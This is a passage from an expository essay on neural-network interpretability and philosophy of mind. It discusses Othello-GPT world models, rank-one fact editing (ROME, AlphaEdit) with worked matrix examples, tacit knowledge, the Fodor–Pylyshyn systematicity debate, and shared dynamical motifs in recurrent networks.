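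Different models therefore arrive at similar arrangements, and this finding is an advance on probes for single squares. But the arrangements could be similar because the models were trained on the same data, and finding them doesn't show that later layers use them.

The board's straight lines may be in the weights rather than the activations. A hidden unit that responds to "this square empty, the next one yours, the one beyond it mine" has a line of the board built into its incoming weights. If later layers contain many such units, the network holds the discs in its activations and the geometry in its weights. Ramsey's disposition objection would have little force against the activations, which are temporary values that later layers take as input, but it would still apply to the geometry, which only shapes how the network responds to those values.

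A separate probe for every square gives 64 × 3 = 192 directions, which could be unrelated or share some structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and combines them with a *tensor product*. This gives each square one list of numbers and each colour another, and represents "mine on this square" by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The 192 directions would then be built from only 67 lists, 64 for squares and 3 for colours, and "mine" would have the same list on every square.

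### Legal moves without a coherent map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence that a network represents the board than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. With 1,000 rows, a program that always rates the seven columns as equally good is right about which moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

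They therefore proposed two stricter measures. *Compression* tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position, and *distinction* tests whether it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions. Both compare continuations many moves long, because two positions can have the same legal next moves but differ in which moves are legal later.

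They tried these measures on transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. But the street map implied by the predicted turns had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks were also fragile. The table includes the share of journeys or games that stayed valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's choices with random legal ones.

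| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, 1% replaced | Valid, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi rides, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The tournament row refers to a second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on games between human experts. Nonlinear probes read its board correctly about 90% of the time, so a probe can be fairly accurate even when the network's model of the game is incoherent. The network's compression score may exaggerate the problem, because two routes to the same position can carry information about the players' style, which a good predictor of human moves would use. Players' style doesn't explain why the network plays illegal moves after a small disturbance.

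The network in the last row is the one Nanda and colleagues edited in their well-known interventions, and it passes every test. Its results are therefore evidence for a world model, though people often cite this work as evidence against world models in Othello-GPT.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict Othello moves uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks a little further on small samples of labelled games. A network that uses the board should then give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71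 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had brought no advantage.

In another experiment, networks that already predicted moves were trained to output the board. The predicted boards often had mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board, which suggests that the networks recover enough of the board to find the legal moves.

It is unclear how far this applies to the network that Li and colleagues trained. The 2025 paper reports in one place that about 90% of its own Othello networks' top predictions are legal, and in another that nearly 100% are. If the lower figure is right, its networks had learned the game much less well than Othello-GPT, whose top prediction is legal 99.99% of the time. Further training also tests which features a network can most easily reuse, and these may differ from the ones it relied on before.

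Still, the result limits what the interventions prove. A street map made only for motorists can also be used to count the churches in a town. If the board in a network's activations is useful only for finding legal moves, it is much less versatile than a street map.

### Local rules

One explanation is that the network handles the board with many narrow rules. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by jylin04 and others, which found that a GPT model trained on Othello relies on "bags of heuristics" and has no coherent world model. One such rule might be that if the latest move was on a particular square, the next disc in line was the opponent's, and the disc after that is the mover's, then the middle disc has flipped to the mover's color. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in individual neurons by fitting decision trees, which are chains of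 yes-or-no questions.

However, local rules are compatible with an inner board. The same paper describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves. Even if hundreds of narrow rules write to the 64 squares and hundreds more read from them, the squares are still the values passed between the two stages, so they are task-decomposed representations. The rules are evidence against a single general procedure for working out the board or the legal moves. Similarly, in modular addition, the coordinates passed between steps are much better established than the method within a step.

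Better evidence against the two-stage account comes from late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer where the network's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board readout, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simple rule that doesn't need the whole board may sometimes be enough. Yet their edits still worked in this half of the game, with an error count of 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves, one of which uses the board.

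They also found a direction for discs that the latest move has flipped. When they removed this direction from the activations for one disc, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but much less complete than for the board itself. Flipped discs are part of what changes between one board and the next, so the network may use this direction to help keep the squares up to date.

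### When a match counts as representation

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a match between a network and the world can ground representational content only if the network *exploits* it. He draws on Shea's work to divide this requirement into two conditions.

The first is *causal sensitivity*, which requires later processing to respond to the internal structure. If the colours of someone's neurons happened to match features of their surroundings, the colours would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second is *success relevance*, which requires the system to succeed at its task because of the match. Patterns in a frog's brain might correspond by chance to the distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches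 flies.

Williams's examples come from language models, but his conditions fit Othello-GPT well. The edits establish causal sensitivity to the state of each square. A map-like reading also needs sensitivity to an internal relation that mirrors the layout of the board, which is unproven. The edits also bear on success relevance. After an edit, the network's board no longer matches the actual game. Its predictions fit the altered board, so some of them are mistakes in the actual game, and when the mismatch is in one square, they are exactly the mistakes that a false belief about that square would produce.

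Activations may also match more than one structure. Those for "Poland" and "Warsaw" could correspond to the political relationship between the two places or merely to how often people write the two words together. Williams proposes adjusting the activations towards one structure and then the other to see which improves performance more. He mentions a study by Chen and colleagues that pushed a model's activations for cities away from their true latitude and longitude, after which the model was worse at naming the cities' countries. The study tested only the match with geography, so word statistics could still be the better explanation.

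Othello-GPT's predictions fit even boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. There are no statistics about what usually follows such a board, so a direct match with the statistics of move sequences can't easily explain these predictions.

According to Williams, what counts as success for a model depends on what its training rewarded. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and nobody had yet written about it, "Warsaw" would be a false answer when asked for the capital, but it would still be the most likely next word. A model trained only to predict the next word would therefore succeed by saying "Warsaw". Later training on human ratings can change what counts as success, because raters may mark an answer down for being false. In random Othello games, predicting the likely moves is the same as predicting the legal ones, since every legal move is equally likely. The two tasks differ in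 tournament games because experts avoid many legal moves.

Othello is also an easy case because the moves determine the board completely, so a network that sees only moves has enough information to reconstruct it. Text doesn't determine the location of Warsaw in the same way. Othello-GPT therefore can't settle whether a language model represents cities or only words about cities, the question that interests Williams most.

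Other philosophers use weaker criteria for representation. In *Representation in Large Language Models*, Cameron Yetman (2025) contrasts representation with memorisation and table look-up, and argues that representation partly drives language models' behaviour. By that contrast, Othello-GPT clearly uses representations, since it handles openings missing from its training data and boards that no game could reach. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including structural ones. They leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Their conclusion about representation is plausible for the state of a single Othello square, because editing the network's representation of that state changes its predicted moves correctly. For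 most of what a large language model might represent, nobody has a list of the parts or a set of rules that determines the correct result of changing one.

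## Facts stored in weights and edited one at a time

An edit to a square in Othello-GPT changes the activations for one position in one game and does not carry over to the next game. A language model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle persists from one text to the next, so it must depend on the weights. Researchers can change a single fact of this kind by adding a small correction to one layer's weights. The method relies on old algebra that shows how a set of weights can hold many associations in superposition and still return each one exactly.

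### A memory made of keys and values

The memory is a table of weights, or *matrix*, called W. It turns one list of numbers, the *key*, into another, the *value*. To store a pair, we multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a table called their *outer product*. To store several pairs, we add up their tables:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

The ᵀ means the key is written as a row. Given a key, the memory returns the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the given key. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, this dot product is 1 for the matching key and 0 for the rest, so the memory returns only the matching key's value.

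For example, let the key (0.6, 0.8) stand for the Space Needle, with the value (5, 10), and the key (0.8, −0.6) for the Eiffel Tower, with the value (10, 5). The weights are as follows:

| | Space Needle | Eiffel Tower | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| first row | 3, 4 | 8, −6 | 11, −2 |
| second row | 6, 8 | 4, −3 | 10, 5 |

Both items contribute to all four weights, but multiplying the weights by the Space Needle's key still gives exactly its value, (5, 10): 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5 and 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10.

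This memory is effectively a look-up table. In the modular addition network, switching on one input unit retrieves the stored list for one number. The two keys here do the same job, except that each uses both input units. So if the embedding in that network stores data for a later step, and not just a disposition to respond, there is equal reason to think this memory does too.

Now suppose we change the Eiffel Tower's key to (1, 0). Its dot product with the Space Needle's key is then 0.6, and the weights become (13, 4) and (11, 8). The Space Needle's key now returns (11, 13), which is its own value plus 0.6 times the Eiffel Tower's, and keys with a larger dot product would mix their values more.

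Adding outer products is only one way to store the pairs. The weights (10, −1.25) and (5, 8.75) return both values exactly, even with the tilted key. Such a solution always exists if no key is a weighted sum of the others. When a memory has more keys than input units, at least one key must be a weighted sum of the others, so exact recall is generally impossible and the best weights are those with the smallest total error.

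### Finding where a fact matters

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer adds two things to a running list of activations: information that attention copies from earlier tokens, and the output of a block of hidden units. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the weights leading out of these hidden units as a memory, with the units' activity as the key and the block's output as the value.

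To find out which layers matter for a fact, they used a procedure called *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

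They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive blocks of hidden units at the same token raised it by 6.6 points, while restoring the outputs of attention there raised it by only 1.6.

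Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that hidden units in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. In some cases an earlier token is decisive, such as "Windows" when the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player.

### Rewriting one association

Their editing method, *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one fact in one layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first needs a key, k\*. This is the average activity of the hidden units at the end of the name, taken over short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it, while leaving the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" much as before. The new weights are

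W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the value the memory currently returns. C is a matrix that summarises which directions the model's keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the correction away from the directions that other keys use most. The correction is a single outer product, so it is a *rank-one* matrix.

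Suppose we want to change the Space Needle's value from (5, 10) to (0, 5) in the memory with the tilted key and the exact weights. The gap is (−5, −5). If we multiplied the gap by the Space Needle's key alone, the Eiffel Tower's output would shift by 0.6 times the gap, or (−3, −3). But with C computed from the two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1.25), so the correction changes only the second column of weights. The rows of the weight matrix become (10, −7.5) and (5, 2.5). The Space Needle's key now returns (0, 5). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), so the change to the second column doesn't affect its output, which remains (10, 5). In a real model with many more keys, the formula can reduce these side effects but not eliminate them.

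To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them, each edited in separately. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not change.

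| | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. When two rival methods were used to make the edit, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

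The formula returns the desired value for k\* whatever the old weights are, even random ones, so successfully inserting a fact is no evidence that the layer stored the old one. The results for paraphrases and similar subjects are more informative, because they show that many wordings of a question pass through the edited spot and that most questions about other subjects are unaffected. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of update to a model that isn't a transformer.

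An inserted fact is easy to recognise as a separate component. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of an edit to the weights can reveal the edited layer. Facts learned in training don't leave an identifiable rank-one change, and they may not be separate in the same way.

### A correction can go almost anywhere

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then editing each fact at nine different layers.

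Tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and including the strength of the trace raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer except the last and so left little variation for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average over all combinations of method and task), and the trace still added at most 3.2 points.

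Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to that of earlier layers, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore isn't evidence that the fact was originally stored in the edited layer.

The component that ROME adds has a separate effect, at least roughly, but nobody has shown by editing that the model's own knowledge of the Space Needle was a component of the same kind. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that the end of the subject's name matters, but they think it answers a different question, about where activations carry the information.

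### Consequences that don't follow

When a fact changes, other facts that depend on it should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to check whether this happens in edited models. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model knew beforehand. The table gives ROME's average scores on GPT-2 XL.

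| What the question tests | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% |
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | the profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |

Of the two other editing methods tested on this model, one did about as well as ROME on average and the other did worse. The edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8% of the time in every setting. ROME did better on larger models, but it did much worse on popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. On GPT-J, it got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

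Not every failure is evidence against separate storage. In the semantic networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon contrasted with their own network, a modeller could also change one proposition without changing its consequences. Meng and colleagues think language models store some facts in only one direction. For example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

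But if the consequences were stored elsewhere, the model should keep giving its old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the others, the model either avoided the question, with words such as "unknown", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The true share of old answers among failed consequences is probably higher, because the sample also seems to include facts that should have stayed the same, for which the old answer would not count as a failure. Even so, the edits clearly disturbed much more than their targets.

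The first row of the table is the most damaging for separability, because a new sibling has no bearing on who Prince's mother is. The reason may be that ROME computes the key from texts that mention Prince but not the relation, so the key represents Prince in general. The value must then supply everything the layer contributes about him, and ROME replaces all of it, protecting only the continuation of "Prince is a". If this is right, such a memory naturally divides into entries for subjects rather than single facts, and the separability objection still has force for individual facts.

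Models can often work out the consequences of a new fact if it appears in their input. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact before each question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", the 7-billion-weight LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. So the same model can use a fact in many combinations when it is given as text, but does this much less well when an editor writes the fact into one layer. This is strong evidence against the edited component in the recombination test. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to pass an edit on to related facts, but still calls logical consequences the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

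### Two thousand edits in a row

Each correction in these tests was made to a fresh copy of the model. When many edits are made to the same copy, their small side effects accumulate. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion weights, and measured the same three things as in the CounterFact test of ROME. MEMIT, the second method in the table, extends ROME by spreading each correction over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

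| LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits | New facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

The last column compares two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT also made the model's writing much more repetitive.

Overlap between keys may cause the damage, since a correction for one key also changes the output for any key that overlaps with it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. *ChainEdit* describes earlier work in which editing one fact was more likely to affect other facts with similar embeddings.

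AlphaEdit tries to stop the leak by restricting each correction to directions that the stored keys don't use, which together form their *null space*. The example with the Eiffel Tower has already shown how this works. Its key, (1, 0), ignores the second column of weights, so a correction confined to that column can't affect it. In general, if K₀ is a table of all the keys to protect, AlphaEdit multiplies a correction Δ by a matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then

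(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every protected key returns the same value as before. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to facts inserted by earlier edits.

The proof is exact, but it applies only approximately to a language model because nobody has a list of all the model's keys. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia. These facts use almost every direction at least slightly, so the method treats directions with very little use as free. After 2,000 edits, the score for similar subjects had fallen by more than 21 points, compared with 40 for ROME, so keeping corrections out of the directions already in use seems to prevent much of the damage. A language model's weights have some room for separate additions, but its facts aren't stored separately from one another.

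### One cause behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a standard in 1990 that helps judge what these edits show. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. It merely conforms to the rule if its answers happen to fit. Davies placed *tacit knowledge* between these two, and it requires a single inner cause for all the answers the rule covers.

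Two networks could both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised the answer to each question separately. In the other, all the questions activate the same component, which produces the answer. The networks have the same dispositions, but only the second has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Changing its shared component changes every answer, whereas changing one memorised answer in the first network doesn't affect the others. Davies's tacit knowledge therefore requires more than the tacit representation that Ramsey rejects, which needs no identifiable component.

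Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that belong together in meaning must lead to their outputs through a common cause.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs must share some internal property that makes the system process them in the same way.

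Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. Their pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no property that would guarantee a common cause.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. A language model represents similar inputs by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to send them along the same path. She may be conceding too much, because in a typical transformer a token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, apart from any position marker. Two questions that both contain "Eiffel Tower" therefore do share an identical property at the start. She needs the weaker condition for later layers, where a token's list of numbers also depends on the preceding words, and for questions that refer to the tower in other ways.

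In ROME, an edit changes the output for any key k by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. A key almost identical to k\*, such as one from a paraphrase, gets almost the whole change, and a key for a similar subject may get a fraction of it. Generalisation and interference are therefore the same process, and inputs share a cause to varying degrees. Davies's condition doesn't allow for degrees, so the replacement departs further from his account than it first appears.

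Budding cites the edits by Meng and colleagues as evidence for a common cause. A single edit changes the answers to paraphrases and leaves answers about other subjects mostly unchanged, as we would expect if all the paraphrases depended on one component. She calls this evidence preliminary and notes that the edits are imperfect, that superposition may blur the boundaries between causes, and that the results of Hase and colleagues make it doubtful that tracing finds the right component.

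Her cautious conclusion is reasonable for paraphrases, since a network that had memorised each wording separately would not respond this way to a single edit. Causal tracing adds some support, because restoring the model's own activations at the end of a name brings back part of the right answer. But the edits show only that the paraphrases share a point where a new output can override the old answer, not that the old answer came from one cause.

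There is good evidence of a common cause for a model's answers to different wordings of one question. But the RippleEdits results are evidence against a common cause for the wider set of inferences that a person who knew the fact could draw, at least for the component that ROME edits. A component also isn't specific to Prince's siblings if editing it disrupts the answer about his mother. A better test of Budding's claim would isolate the component that the model learned for a fact, remove it, and check that the model loses every answer that depends on the fact and no others. The erasure experiments by Hase and colleagues come close, but they train the model to avoid the old answer without first isolating whatever produced it.

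## Networks that reuse learned parts in new combinations

After a ROME edit adds the fact that Prince has a sibling to a language model, the model often can't combine the new fact with others it already had. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks should have this kind of trouble in general, because their representations lack parts that can be recombined. Philosophers still argue about the dilemma the paper posed for connectionists.

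### The dilemma

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Abilities that come in families like this are *systematic*. Language is also *productive*, since a limited stock of words and rules yields an unlimited number of sentences. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that philosophers usually explain both properties by compositionality. In a classical system, the representation of "Jerry loves Paul" contains one symbol for each man and one for loving. Swapping the men's symbols produces the representation of "Paul loves Jerry".

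Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network must fall into one of two cases:

1. Its representations have no constituents of this kind. In that case, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports the argument, understanding each sentence would be an independent capacity. Nothing would explain why a network that understands one of the two sentences also understands the other.
2. Its representations have constituents, and the network processes them according to their arrangement. The network then merely *implements* a classical system, as silicon chips do, and adds nothing to the psychological explanation.

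Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the second case was possible. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) quotes their remark that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture". Connectionists disliked this option because it left them with no theory of their own. But it is compatible with decomposability, because a network that implements a symbol system has parts that work in new combinations. Only in the first case would networks lack such parts.

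*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa that compositional representations don't guarantee systematicity. Suppose a program has symbols for Ann, Bill and loving, but its rules allow only Ann's symbol in first place. It can combine these symbols to represent "Ann loves Bill" but not "Bill loves Ann". To explain systematicity, a classical theorist therefore has to assume suitable rules as well as symbols, just as a connectionist has to assume suitable training.

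### Binding two words to two roles

Paul Smolensky tried to show that a network can have constituents without having symbols. The difficulty is that if each word is a pattern of activity, adding the patterns doesn't preserve each word's role. If Ann is (3, 1) and Bill is (1, 5), their sum is (4, 6) whether Ann loves Bill or Bill loves Ann.

Smolensky's solution was to give each role a pattern too, and to combine each word with its role in a *tensor product*. This is the same multiplication as in the outer products that store facts in weights, but here it produces activations. Let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the beloved's role be (1, −1). "Ann loves Bill" is then the sum of two small grids:

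| | Ann as lover | Bill as beloved | "Ann loves Bill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| first row | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 |
| second row | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 6, −4 |

To find the lover, we multiply each row of the sum by the lover's role, add up, and divide by 2:

- first row: (4 + 2)/2 = 3
- second row: (6 − 4)/2 = 1

This is Ann's pattern, (3, 1). The same calculation with the beloved's role, (1, −1), gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (6 + 4)/2 = 5, which is Bill's pattern. The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. "Bill loves Ann" has the rows (4, −2) and (6, 4), so the two sentences now have different representations, and the same procedure recovers the words from both.

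We can also replace one word without changing the other. If Carol is (0, 4), her grid has rows (0, 0) and (4, 4). Subtracting Ann's grid and adding Carol's changes the rows of the sum to (1, −1) and (9, −1). The lover is now (0, 4), and the beloved is still (1, 5). So with a fixed pair of roles, the words pass the tests of part reading and recombination. The code also allows each word to have a separate effect if later processing reads the code in the same way.

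Productivity requires larger representations. To represent "Carol thinks that Ann loves Bill", we could treat the inner sentence as a word represented by four numbers and bind it to its own role, which takes eight numbers. Each further level of embedding doubles the total, so ten levels need 4,096 numbers. A real network would have to compress this representation and accept some interference.

### Do the recovered words do any work?

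Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's constituents are not actually present in the network. When a classical system represents a sentence, the symbol for Ann is physically present, and later processes can respond to it. Ann's pattern, (3, 1), does not appear among the activations 4, 2, 6 and −4. They argued that only these four activations have causal effects, and that it is irrelevant that someone could calculate Ann's pattern from them.

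But a later layer can do the same calculation. A unit that receives the two numbers in the first row through weights of ½ each has the value 3 whenever Ann is the lover, whoever the beloved is. Together with a similar unit for the second row, it gives Ann's complete pattern. The network then responds only to the lover's identity, even though no single activation carries it. Fodor and McLaughlin thought this kind of separate effect was impossible.

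They were right that the arithmetic alone doesn't establish such an effect. We can get the same four numbers by binding (4, 6) to the role (1, 0) and (2, −4) to the role (0, 1), then adding the results. On that analysis, the constituents are the sum of the two words' patterns and the difference between them. Whether the constituents are Ann and Bill depends on which patterns the particular network's later weights pick out.

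Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky's scheme doesn't guarantee that a network that can represent one sentence can also represent the other. That is true, but Aizawa's argument suggests that the classical scheme doesn't guarantee it either.

### Millière's way out

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks the dilemma is false. According to the abstract of his talk at the Australian National University, recent networks can recombine what they have learned much as people do. He says experiments on their internal workings suggest that they use representations with constituent structure, and process them in ways that don't depend on what the constituents are about. But he denies that they merely implement a classical system, because they compose patterns through "fuzzy variable binding".

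A classical program binds a variable to exactly one value, but attention in a transformer can take 95% of the information for a role from one word and 5% from another. Millière and Buckner describe one mechanism that gives each person and attribute an abstract label. In a text that says Ann lives in Paris and Bill lives in Rome, the model would add one pattern to its activations for both "Ann" and "Paris", and a different one to those for "Bill" and "Rome". It could then match people to cities by their labels. This is simpler than Smolensky's scheme because it binds by adding patterns instead of multiplying them.

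Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders could call fuzzy binding an imperfect implementation of classical binding. The two descriptions differ in what they explain only when the fuzziness affects behaviour. For instance, if a model confuses two people more often when their activations are similar, Millière's description explains the error, while the classical one treats it as a fault. In their joint survey, Millière and Cameron Buckner are more cautious than Millière is in the abstract of his talk, and leave open whether transformers implement a classical architecture.

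Behavioural tests haven't settled whether networks reuse learned parts in new combinations. Millière and Buckner describe artificial languages in which researchers control exactly what a network sees in training. Standard transformers almost perfectly handle familiar words in new positions within a familiar structure, but they fail almost completely at new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work attributes part of this failure to superficial quirks of the test, and transformers do much better when researchers remove those quirks.

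Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. It followed new instructions with human-level accuracy and made human-like mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations, such as a larger number of repetitions. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the original problem remains, but that there are excellent reasons to reject the conclusion that networks can at best implement a classical system.

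One reason for the stalemate is that a network's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it has learned the right parts. A network can succeed through memory or shortcuts, and it can fail despite having the right parts. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a program that represents shape and colour separately but treats blue objects as very rare. The program might label a blue circle red, even though its representation is compositional by design.

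### One memory for many tasks

Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo looked for reusable parts in *recurrent* networks, whose units feed their activations back into the network at the next time step. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), they trained them on 15 related tasks modelled on animal experiments. In a typical task, the network receives a direction, must remember it after the signal disappears, and then responds in that direction. In another task, it must respond in the opposite direction.

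A single unit can store a value through feedback. Suppose the unit connects to itself with a weight of 1 and replaces negative totals with zero. If its value is 5 and no other input arrives, it stays at 5 indefinitely. If a signal of −10 arrives, the total is −5, so the unit drops to 0. The input has erased the stored value without changing the weights.

Remembering a direction takes more units. Driscoll and colleagues found that the networks do this with a *ring attractor*, a circle of stable states with one point for each direction. Activity that starts near the circle settles onto it and stays there. Tasks that require remembering a direction share the same ring. The researchers call recurring patterns like this one *dynamical motifs*. Others include boundaries between two decisions and rotations of the activity. Trained networks learned a further task quickly by reconfiguring motifs they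 already had. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) also reports that networks trained on a library of tasks learn new ones quickly in this way.

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) examined how activity in a network trained on the same 15 tasks changed with the fixation signal, an input that cues the network to wait. With the signal near 1, the activity settled into a ring-like family of states that preserved the direction. With the signal at 0, all the trajectories the researchers started from different points collapsed to a single state. The same weights therefore maintain a memory in one phase of a task and erase it in another.

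This makes a motif an unusual sort of part. It is neither a group of weights, since the same weights can produce the ring or the single state, nor a pattern of activations, since the network occupies only one point of the ring at a time. That point is a task-decomposed representation, because it is the output of the step that takes in the direction and the input to the step that responds. Its position on a circle of directions is also map-like, as in the network that adds numbers. Ramsey could still call the whole ring a disposition, because most of it consists of states that the network could enter but hasn't.

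The ring clearly passes the recombination test because it keeps its function when combined with different responses. The best evidence that the motifs have separate effects comes from networks whose units could take only positive values. In those networks, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired performance on some tasks but not others.

Such interventions are necessary because similar activity can hide different connections. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) makes this point with two tiny networks. The following version uses invented numbers. Both networks have two units, *x* and *y*, and *y* halves at every step. The rules for *x* differ:

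- first network: next *x* = ½*x*
- second network: next *x* = ½*x* + ½*y*

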